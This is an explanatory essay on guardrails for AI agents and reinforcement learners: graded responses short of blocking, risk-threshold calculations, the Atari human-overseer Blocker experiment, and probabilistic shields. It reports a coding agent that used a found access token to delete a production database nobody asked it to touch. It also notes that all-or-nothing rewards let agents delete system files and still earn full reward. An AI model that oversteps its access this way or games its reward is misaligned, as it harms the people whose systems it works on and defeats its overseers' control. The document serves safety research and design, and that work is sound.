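# Guardrail strictness and agent exploration: graded interventions and sandboxed training

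## Why blocking every risky action is costly, and what lies between allowing and blocking

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. Some agents are reinforcement learners, programs that improve by trial and error in a game, a simulator or a robot's body. Others are language models with tools. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this second kind as a foundation model joined to modules for planning, tool use and memory, which carries out multi-step tasks and adjusts to the results. A guardrail is a check outside the agent that determines what happens to each action the agent proposes. The simplest guardrails either allow an action or block it, and stricter ones block more.

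Suppose a coding agent has to repair a company's database. It can read tables, run queries, edit scripts and restart the server, but its credentials also let it delete the whole database. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next command from what it has observed. During training, the agent receives a reward, a number such as 1 if the repaired database passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high rewards become more common. The agent doesn't know at the start which commands work, so it has to explore by trying some. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines exploration as taking actions that don't look ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. Exploration is dangerous because the agent doesn't understand the consequences of these actions well.

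A similar incident happened in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that builds software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays the founder's account that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the perspective of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. While working on an unrelated problem, it found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and it sent a single delete request, which Railway's servers carried out immediately. Railway later recovered the data.

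Mistakes of this sort have different consequences in training and in use. In training, the policy changes in response to what happens, so a failed repair teaches the agent something, and the repair may be only an exercise. In use, the policy is usually fixed and somebody is waiting for a working database, so a mistake produces little of value beyond a log entry and perhaps a lesson for the next version. But mistakes in training do little harm only if their effects stay inside the training environment. Jiang and colleagues point out that a training algorithm can reset an episode (one attempt at a task, from start to finish) without undoing the agent's deletions and outside requests. They add that rewards for tool use are typically all-or-nothing, so an agent that deletes system files to free up space still receives its full reward if it completes the task.

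### Two costs of strictness

If a guardrail blocks every command that could delete data, the agent never sees what these commands do. It cannot discover that dropping a temporary table is harmless, or that deleting a corrupt index would fix the problem. Blocking also doesn't reliably teach the agent caution. For example, the reinforcement learners in *Trial without Error* (2017) avoided catastrophic actions only after trying them.

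According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), when a safety filter replaces an unsafe action with a fixed fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy. Very different unsafe proposals can then lead to the same executed action and the same reward, so the agent gets little information about how to change to avoid the next override. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three options for designers. If they add the filter only after training, the policy may never learn to act safely on its own. If they add it during training, exploration is safer, but the policy may come to rely on the filter. They can also feed the filter's corrections into the learning, so that the agent learns to propose safe actions directly. *CBF-RL* (2025) tested policies with and without a filter, using simulated agents moving among obstacles.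 Policies trained with only the filter did well while it stayed on and markedly worse without it. Policies trained with both the filter and a reward adjusted for safety reached the goal with or without the filter.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a serious counterargument. It proves that an agent can train with every action passing through the filter and still learn the best policy the safety constraint permits, although it notes that most researchers expect hard filtering to hurt learning. This is compatible with the *CBF-RL* result, because the proof covers an agent operating with its filter, while the experiment removed the filter. The proof is less reassuring for the database agent, whose guardrail cannot identify the safe states exactly. If the guardrail wrongly blocks the one command that would fix the database, even the best policy it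 allows will fail.

The other drawback of a strict guardrail is that it wrongly blocks harmless actions. A guardrail's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. If an agent issues 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, a guardrail with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% will stop nine of the dangerous commands and about 50 harmless ones. More than four in five of its blocks are then mistakes, even though both error rates seem low, because harmless commands are so much more common.

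Measured costs vary a good deal:

- *SkillGuard* (2026) tested a system that denies an agent's add-on skills any permission not declared in advance. Success on harmless tasks fell from 87.1% to 80.6% over 124 runs. Two of the agent programs, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, lost nothing, and the drop came from a third, Codex.
- *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports that one rigid defence wrongly refused 22.2% of harmless tasks on average, across six agents that operate a computer through its screen.
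- In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an unguarded agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. With a guardrail whose false positive rate was 2.68% it completed 59.20%, and with one at 26.76% only 45.15%.

The embodied-agent benchmark also shows why false positives can't simply be tuned away. Giving the guardrails a camera image as well as text lowered their false positive rates, but it also diluted the danger signal and let more attacks through. Checks on the agent's detailed plan raised more false alarms than checks on its perceptions, probably because concrete plans are full of action verbs that look alarming out of context. *StepGuard* (2026) found something similar in a manual analysis of its own guardrail's 307 false positives. Of these, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 25.7% were cases where the agent had safely handled something suspicious.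 A database agent uses sensitive tools constantly, so it is especially likely to trigger such false alarms.

### Responses between allowing and blocking

A guardrail has other options than yes and no. The table runs roughly from the loosest response to the strictest.

| Response | What the agent still learns | What damage remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The full result of the action | All of it |
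| Allow and log | The full result; the record can also train later agents or guardrails | All of it, the first time |
| Limit resources (time, memory, network access, money, attempts) | The result, up to the cap | Anything that fits under the cap |
| Warn | The advice, and the full result if the agent goes ahead | All of it, if the agent goes ahead |
| Rewrite, or return for revision | The result of the safer action, and the objection if the guardrail gives one; never the result of the original | Harm from a revision that only looks safer |
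| Ask a person | The person's answer, and the result if the answer is yes | Whatever the person approves by mistake, plus delay |
| Block | That the guardrail refused the action | None from this action; the task may fail, or the agent may find another route |
| End the run | Almost nothing | None from later actions; a half-finished repair may stay half-finished |

The order is rough because a response's strength depends on the action. A cap on running time would stop a runaway query from locking up the database for hours, but it would not have protected PocketOS, where one quick request deleted the database.

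Working systems usually implement a few of these responses. *MAS-Guard* (2026) has four: allow the action, give the agent feedback without stopping it, pause for the user's confirmation, and block. When its checks disagree about an action, the system applies the most restrictive verdict. This keeps the outcome predictable, but adding a check can only make the system stricter. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses responses from the two ends of the table. One type of policy terminates the run before the agent reasons about a forbidden request, and another only inserts step-by-step guidance into the agent's planning. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) distinguishes actions the agent should revise from tasks it should drop, and sends the agent different instructions in each case.

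A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. It is not in the table because the choice to use one is separate from the verdict on an action. *AgentTrust* (2026) explains that sandboxes constrain where actions execute, and that a guardrail that passes verdicts on actions can be added on top of any of them. The guardrail can then reasonably block a deletion command on the live server but allow the same command on a copy.

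### A threshold, worked as an illustration

How likely must harm be before a guardrail should step in? A small calculation gives a feel for it. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured them. Let V be the value of the finished repair, H the harm if the action destroys the database, p the probability of that harm, and L the value of what the agent learns, which it gains whether the action goes well or badly. Blocking is worth zero. Allowing is worth

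(1 − p)V + L − pH

and this is above zero when

p < (V + L) / (V + H).

We assume the repair has a value of V = 10. The harm from losing the database is H = 990 on the live server, but H = 10 in a sandbox with a fresh copy at hand.

| | Learning worth nothing (L = 0) | Learning worth half the repair (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Live server (H = 990) | allow below 1% | allow below 1.5% |
| Sandbox (H = 10) | allow below 50% | allow below 75% |

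Counting the value of learning raises the live-server threshold by half a percentage point, while containing the harm multiplies it by fifty. For learning alone to raise the threshold to 50% on the live server, L would have to be 490, or forty-nine times the value of the repair. L could be that high in training, where one lesson may help with thousands of later repairs. But if the agent can learn the same lesson on a copy, there is no reason to risk the live server.

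When L is zero, the threshold is V / (V + H), the penalty for a false positive divided by the sum of the penalties for a false positive and a false negative. This is a standard result for classification with unequal penalties, and Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* is the classic source on that subject.

The sandbox row makes sandboxes look slightly better than they are, because a repair made on a copy is worth 10 only if someone can carry it over to the real database. If the run is only for training and nothing carries over, V drops to zero and the threshold becomes L / H, which is still much higher in the sandbox (about 50%) than on the live server (about 0.5%). Both sandbox figures also assume that the sandbox contains the effects of the agent's actions.

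Like isolation, making actions reversible lowers H. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, a better planner, prompt or model cannot remove the need to compensate for it, and that only a change to the tools can, such as an undo function or a workflow that leaves the irreversible step until last. Railway made such a change after the PocketOS deletion. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, and Railway (2026) extended the delay to requests sent by programs, so that an agent could no longer destroy data in one step. This lowered H without changing the agents.

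Losing data can do harm even if the data eventually comes back, as 30 hours of outage suggest. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) therefore distinguishes two estimates of what recovery would cost. The optimistic estimate is the lowest cost of any route back, and the pessimistic one is the worst-case cost of a recovery plan that always works. The paper suggests that an agent without an acceptable worst-case budget should turn to a human before acting.

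Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter standard for undoing. An action can be undone only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. A backup meets only the first requirement. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written since. They also sorted 536 real tools into five classes of reversibility, and of the 203 that do more than read, 115 fell into the least recoverable class. That share is uncertain because the labels are drafts made with AI help, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, only 75 of the ratings matched. Still, a designer who relies on undo to keep H low should check whether it works for each tool.

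The guardrail can also ask a person. Suppose a question takes up time worth 1 to the person, who always answers correctly. Asking is then worth (1 − p)V − 1. Leaving learning aside, it beats allowing when pH exceeds 1, and it beats blocking when (1 − p)V exceeds 1. On the live server, the guardrail should allow below about 0.1%, ask from there up to 90%, and block above that. In the sandbox, it can allow anything below 10% without asking. *CATWAY* (2026) derives a similar pair of cut-offs for robots choosing whether to execute, ask or refuse. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) derives the boundary between acting and asking for voice assistants, where an order may have come from the television instead of the user. Its threshold likewise rises with the harm a wrong action would do.

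Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a guard model with an adjustable boundary between executing an action and asking about it first. For each action, the model assigns probabilities to execute, ask and refuse. If refuse is the most probable, the model refuses. Otherwise, the action runs only if execute's share of the combined probability of execute and ask reaches a threshold, which a deployer can adjust without retraining. A higher threshold leads to more needless questions, while a lower one lets more actions run that the model should have asked about. Off-the-shelf models mostly avoided one of these errors by making the other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, asked needlessly about only 3.70% of the actions it should have executed, but executed more than 57% of those it should have asked about.

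The calculation's weakest assumption is that the person approving actions never makes mistakes or gets tired. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded harmless runs under their own guard and found that it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. People who see that many prompts start to approve them without checking properly.

The formula leaves out two things that matter more than the choice of V. The first is uncertainty about p. Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown, so estimates of p are least accurate where the calculation is most needed. With a threshold of 1%, a guardrail must distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, which is hard for a classifier. A threshold of 50% works with much rougher estimates, which is another argument for containment.

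The other is that some harms can't be offset by any gain. An action with p = 0.5% on the live server is worth 5 on average, so the formula allows it. A hundred such actions are worth 500 on average and, if the risks are independent, carry a 39% chance of at least one destroyed database. A company that would not survive that loss can't make up for it with later gains. For catastrophes that must not happen even once, a designer needs a limit on the probability itself. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) combines the two tests. An agent may proceed only if its expected loss is under one limit and the probability of serious harm is under another. Otherwise, it abstains or gathers more information.

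### The proposals of 2016

Amodei and colleagues list "safe exploration" as one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning. Their running example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They note that common exploration methods, which choose actions at random or treat untried ones optimistically, do nothing to avoid dangerous actions. Engineers often hard-code rules against known dangers. For instance, a robot helicopter might override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list everything that might go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid.

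Several of the alternatives Amodei and colleagues propose act on H or p. In simulated exploration, the agent tries risky actions in a simulator, where a crash does little harm. They expect some real-world exploration to remain necessary because simulators are imperfect, but the agent could learn about danger in simulation and then act more conservatively outside it. Bounded exploration lets the agent run freely within a region where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm. A quadcopter, for example, could explore while flying high enough that someone has time to correct its mistakes. A related idea relies on a trusted policy and a model of the environment. The agent may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could still pull out in time.

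Their last proposal is human oversight, in which a person checks potentially unsafe actions. They were not optimistic about it, because the agent may need to explore too often for a person to keep up, or too fast for a person to judge. For oversight to be practical, the agent would have to be good at telling which of its actions are genuinely risky and have something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

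## Blocking every catastrophe in Atari games, by a person and then by a classifier

In 2017, a year after Amodei and colleagues voiced these doubts, William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans tested human oversight on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. For about four and a half hours, a human overseer blocked the catastrophic actions the agent proposed. A classifier trained to imitate the overseer's decisions then took over for the rest of training.

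Dying in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The agent had to learn to score well without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

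### From the overseer to the Blocker

Two of the researchers acted as the overseer, checking each action the agent proposed before it reached the game, which was slowed down. The overseer let safe actions through. When an action would have led to a catastrophe, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. The software recorded each proposed action, the state of the game at that moment, and whether the overseer had blocked the action.

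The researchers then paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of classifier suited to images, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the overseer would have blocked. They called this network the Blocker. It worked from larger colour images, while the agent saw small greyscale ones. With the Blocker in the overseer's place, the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stayed on permanently, so it could still catch a catastrophic action that the agent tried at random late in training. (Claude Code's auto mode now has a classifier in a similar position, between a coding agent and the commands it proposes.)

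The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. Saunders and colleagues wanted an extremely low false negative rate and accepted false positives to get it. Their procedure starts with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raises it gradually until the agent can learn the game. Someone who started with a loose threshold would discover that it was too loose only when a catastrophe occurred. The procedure ends at roughly the strictest setting under which the agent can still learn, but that setting is not guaranteed to be strict enough. If the Blocker gives some catastrophic actions lower scores than harmless actions the agent needs, no threshold can block the catastrophic actions and allow the harmless ones. In Pong and Space Invaders, the researchers found a threshold that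 worked.

A blocked action has to be replaced with another. Ideally the Blocker would also learn which safe action the overseer would have substituted, but the researchers used simpler methods. In Pong, the Blocker always substituted "up", which moves the paddle away from the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement and removed the shot. In Road Runner, it substituted nothing, and the agent took the penalty and had to choose again until it picked an action the Blocker allowed.

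To replace an action, the designer must know in advance which actions are safe. The agent then experiences the result of an action it did not propose, which raises the separate problem of how the learning algorithm should treat that result. Making the agent choose again doesn't require this knowledge, and the action that reaches the game is always one the agent chose. But the Blocker then has to judge several actions correctly instead of one, and it could block them all. To prevent this, the Blocker always allows the action with the lowest danger score, even when every available action is dangerous.

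### Results

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Road Runner was harder. Without oversight, the agent died on the first level once every 200 frames. With the first Blocker, it still died once every 500 frames, because it eventually found cases that the Blocker misjudged. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced the rate to one death every 10,000 frames.

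Those 20 minutes reduced deaths by a factor of 20, whereas the first Blocker had reduced them by a factor of 2.5. A classifier that imitates a person also copies the person's mistakes, and someone who labels game frames for hours will make some. The corrected Blocker still did not meet the original goal, because a rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame is about a hundred deaths in a million frames.

The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not seen in training. The researchers tested it with agents that had different network designs, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents still mastered the game. The overseer therefore has to do the work only once per task, rather than once per agent. But Pong is a very easy case, since the Blocker only has to learn where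 the paddle is and which way it is about to move.

### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues trained a second group of agents to test whether a penalty would be enough without blocking. A person blocked their catastrophes at first, as before, but afterwards the agents only received a penalty and their actions went through. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut all rewards to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty of that size, so the comparison there is weaker. In principle, the penalized agents should have caused a few catastrophes and then stopped. They caused far fewer than agents without oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling toward zero in any of the three games.

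The researchers considered two explanations for the agent's attempted catastrophes in Pong. The agent draws its actions at random from its policy's probabilities, so it might sometimes draw a bad one by chance. Or further training might overwrite what it had learned about catastrophes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To tell these explanations apart, they switched off the randomness, the learning, or both, and counted how often the agent attempted a catastrophe.

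| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent draws actions at random from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate was higher when only the randomness was switched off. Switching off the learning brought it down in both rows. After a Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

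This is good evidence that continued learning causes the relapses, but it is less direct than it looks. The Blocker was still checking the tested agent's actions, so the agent's attempts stood in for the catastrophes that a penalised agent would have caused. The test also captured the agent at only one point in its learning. Because the probability swings so widely, the zero in the table may partly reflect when the researchers stopped the learning.

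Two other papers support the forgetting explanation. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described how such forgetting would happen. A neural network agent trains on its recent experience or on a sample of all its experience. Once it reliably avoids a catastrophe, examples of that catastrophe become a vanishing share of its training data, and nothing keeps the network from forgetting that the catastrophe is bad. The agent then has to repeat it to relearn this. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, found the same kind of interference in a large study, where learning one segment of a game often increased the network's prediction errors in others.

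Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy that resembles the Blocker. They trained a separate "fear model" to predict whether a catastrophe is likely within a set number of steps, and lowered the agent's estimate of a state's value in proportion to that prediction. They stored dangerous states separately, which is possible because there are few of them, and drew half of every training batch for the fear model from that store. On simple test problems, agents with a fear model learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they scored higher and had fewer catastrophes. But the fear model doesn't block anything, so the agent has to cause real catastrophes to fill the store, whereas the Blocker learned from attempts that a person had stopped.

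Forgetting remains a problem for safe learning. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated robots that lose a limb and later get it back, and that must keep to a speed limit throughout. Existing methods generally failed to both respect the limit and retain earlier skills. This setting is harder than Pong in one respect, because the robot's body changes, whereas the Pong agent relapsed even though only its own policy had changed.

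Penalties can also make agents too cautious. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents to cross a small island without stepping into the water. Penalties early in training left the agents with low value estimates for every square, safe or not, and they ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. They avoided the water but seldom reached the goal. Agents that also received each square's distance from the water learned to cross.

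An agent also learns little from a block. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that the agent learns that an action was unacceptable but not what to do instead. In their example, a supervisor intervenes when a simulated lander descends too fast near the ground. An agent that learns only to avoid interventions can do so by never going near the ground. The Atari agents did not have this difficulty because they also received the game's score.

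### Why blocking did not slow learning

The blocked agents improved faster than the penalised ones and reached higher scores. The researchers had thought that frequently replacing actions might make the games harder to learn, since it changes what follows from an action, but they saw no sign of this. However, the comparison was with penalised agents rather than unrestricted ones, so it shows that blocking hindered the agents less than penalties did, but not whether it hindered them at all.

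The test was also favourable because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that an agent can avoid at the last moment. A paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames before the ball gets past the paddle. To prevent lost points, an overseer would need enough skill at the game to recognise that early mistake, and would have to correct the agent's play long before anything looked wrong.

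*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that filtering causes no loss in final performance, but it assumes that the filter steps in only when an action would lead to a state from which the agent cannot be guaranteed to avoid failure. When an agent can avoid a catastrophe at the last moment, almost every state is still safe, so a classifier that judges one step at a time can come close to such a filter. If the catastrophe has distant causes, however, the filter has to identify the states where it is already too late to guarantee safety. An overly cautious filter will block many harmless actions, and the proof will no longer apply.

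The agents also lost very little by being blocked. An agent can play Pong well without using the bottom strip of the screen. In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the agent did not appear to use this strategy, so forbidding it did no harm. The database agent would lose more if deletions were blocked, because it may have to delete something to make its repair.

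### The labour formula

The overseer's time is the weak point of the scheme, and Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for it:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time, t is the time the person needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophic observations that the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to look at for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

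0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

The ratio ρ was low because an untrained agent blunders constantly. After about 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had begun with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, the calculation would have been

0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds ≈ 110 days,

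and that is without sleep. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which the researchers treat as the limit of human speed, it would take two weeks. All this labour would go into teaching a classifier that a paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen.

An agent that rarely errs produces few examples for training its guardrail. In 4.4 hours, the overseer looked at about 20,000 observations. If an agent errs once in 100,000 observations, that sample would contain 0.2 catastrophes on average, and most likely none. The same goes for any learned blocker whose examples come from the agent it guards, and the problem gets worse as agents improve. Saunders and colleagues note that an agent that learns faster can require more human time, because it stops making mistakes before the Blocker has enough examples.

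Blocking can also prevent the agent from producing the examples needed to train the classifier. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After a person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours of labelling. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right, which was easy because they controlled the game.

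Handing over to a classifier still saved a lot of work. The 2018 conference version of *Trial without Error* compares the four hours of labelling in Space Invaders with the 125 hours a person would have needed to supervise training until the agent reached its final level. At the paper's rate of 40,000 frames in four hours, however, supervising all 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The lower figure fits if only every fourth frame needed a label, since the agent chose a new action once every four frames. The scheme is much less practical for games where some dangers appear late. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, and a person would have to watch for at least a year. The researchers concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale even to other Atari games.

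One solution is to collect examples from worse agents. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively and so run into many catastrophes early. The next year, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used a version of this idea to test agents. Their simulated humanoid, which had to stand without falling, failed only about once in 110,000 episodes. To predict its failures, they trained a classifier on the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent. With this classifier, they typically needed no more than 33 episodes to find a starting position that led to a fall. The method depends on weak agents failing in ways related to those of strong ones. A capable agent may also make mistakes that weaker agents never get far enough to make, and a classifier trained only on the weaker agents' mistakes would not recognise them.

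Saunders raised a similar problem in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020). If an agent reaches some situations only late in training, either a person has to watch throughout or something has to detect the new situation and call the person back. He also doubted that people can always react in time, since even safety drivers in self-driving cars find this hard. The Atari overseers could slow the game down to give themselves more time to react.

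*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has since reduced the human labour in a different way, while training a robot arm on five tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. With an established method that relies on human corrections, a person controlled the arm for 54.03% of training steps. The new system reduced this to 0.77%, and average success after training rose from 83.67% to 89.67%. The system learns when to let the policy being trained control the arm, when to steer the arm back towards a demonstrated movement, and when to hand control to a program written for the task. Too much help would keep the policy from improving, so the system regularly withholds help for a while to test how well the policy performs without it.

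Automatic helpers controlled the arm for about 55% of the steps, taking over nearly all of the person's share, so the arm needed no less help overall. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers tried leaving out the task program. Much of the remaining human labour therefore comes before training, when someone writes a program with rough instructions for the task. A person also stayed on hand to stop the arm, mostly early on, when the untrained policy could still move it into unsafe positions.

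## Shields with an adjustable risk threshold

The Atari Blocker learned from examples of catastrophic actions, which become scarce as an agent improves. A shield is a guardrail computed from a model of the environment, so it doesn't need such examples. A program uses the model to calculate how dangerous each action is, including dangers many steps ahead, and the shield allows only actions that are safe enough.

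The first shields blocked every action that carried any chance of later harm. In an environment with some randomness, that can rule out almost every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a shield whose strictness a designer can adjust with a single number, δ (delta).

### From a model to a list of allowed actions

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard description of decision-making under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters. For the database agent, a state might record whether the server is running and whether a backup exists.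 The action "restart the server" might leave the server running with probability 98% and crash it with probability 2%.

Jansen and colleagues first remove everything from the model that doesn't affect safety. One of their test cases is Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The remaining dots affect the score but not the chance that a ghost catches the player, so the safety model can omit them. This shrinks the model of a typical maze from about 10<sup>50</sup> states to about 10<sup>12</sup>. The researchers estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes and counting how often they turned each way for each approximate position of the player.

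Next, a program called a model checker computes a risk for each action. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after the action, assuming that the agent then behaves as safely as possible. Let v(a) be the risk of action a, and let v* be the lowest risk among the actions available in that state. The shield allows action a if

δ × v(a) ≤ v*

and blocks it otherwise. Put differently, an action may be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one available. δ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value is stricter.

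Suppose the database agent can choose between three commands, with risks invented for the illustration:

| Setting | Highest risk allowed | Repair a copy (1%) | Repair in place (2%) | Drop and rebuild (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 1% | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| δ = 0.5 | 2% | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| δ = 0.1 | 10% | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| δ = 0 | no limit | allowed | allowed | allowed |

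The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. The limit also changes with the state. If the safest available command had a 20% risk, δ = 0.5 would allow commands with a risk of up to 40%. A fixed limit of 2% would block every command in that state.

### When the safest action is to do nothing

At δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest action in every state, which is often to stay put. In Jansen and colleagues' second test case, forklifts in a warehouse carry packages to a crowded exit. If waiting in an empty aisle is even slightly safer than driving towards the exit, the strictest shield keeps the forklift waiting, so it never delivers anything.

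Their remedy is to weaken the shield temporarily. When the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ slightly, which makes more actions available, and restores the old value once progress resumes. This requires no new model checking because the shield already stores every action's risk and only has to compare it with a different limit.

Jansen and colleagues also note that accepting small risks early can limit risk in the long term. Suppose a damaged database has a 0.5% chance of failing permanently each day it runs, and a repair has a 2% chance of destroying it but otherwise ends the danger. A shield that calculates risks only one day ahead compares these two figures and blocks the repair unless δ is 0.25 or lower. It makes the same comparison every day, so a blocked repair stays blocked, and the database has a 39% chance of failing within 100 days.

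Looking further ahead solves this particular problem. Over five days, waiting is already riskier than repairing (about 2.5% against 2%), so even the strictest shield would choose the repair. But a longer horizon takes more computation, and the model's errors accumulate with every step. Jansen and colleagues used a horizon of ten steps.

The experiments compared simple reinforcement learners with and without a shield across 300 training games in each maze. The agent earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it.

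| Maze | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the player rarely or never won. Looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being slowly surrounded, because every available action may already be dangerous by the time the risk appears in the calculation. In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%, and shielding more crossings made little further difference.

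These tests suited the method because the researchers could watch the ghosts and forklifts for as long as they needed before training. Even so, computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

### Small risks that add up

A shield that evaluates each action separately doesn't limit the total risk an agent takes. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the safest course has a 10% chance of ending badly, and the agent has two opportunities to take a riskier action. Taking either one alone raises the total risk to 19% if the agent is otherwise careful, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. Taking both raises it to 27.1%. The shield's calculation assumes at each step that the agent will be careful from then on, but the shield doesn't enforce this.

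When a state offers an action with no risk, v* is zero, and every risky action fails the test for any δ above zero, even if its risk is one in a billion. All the benchmark tasks that Heck and colleagues used had a risk-free course, and the δ-shield was exactly as strict on them as the original shields.

A variant that limits the increase in risk, instead of the ratio, avoids this problem but was hard to tune. In a power-management task, where the agent should serve requests before its battery runs out, the variant had a limit of 1% but allowed every action a greedy agent chose, and the agent failed 47.9% of the time. In a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, with a limit of 10%, it allowed only 2% of a greedy agent's choices.

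Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can keep every agent's total risk within a set limit and also never interfere with an agent that already respects the limit. Suppose the limit is 50% and an agent is placed at random in one of two equally likely rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door. An agent that would choose the fatal door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, while an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die. If an agent in the first room is about to choose the fatal door, whether the shield should intervene depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, which the shield never observes.

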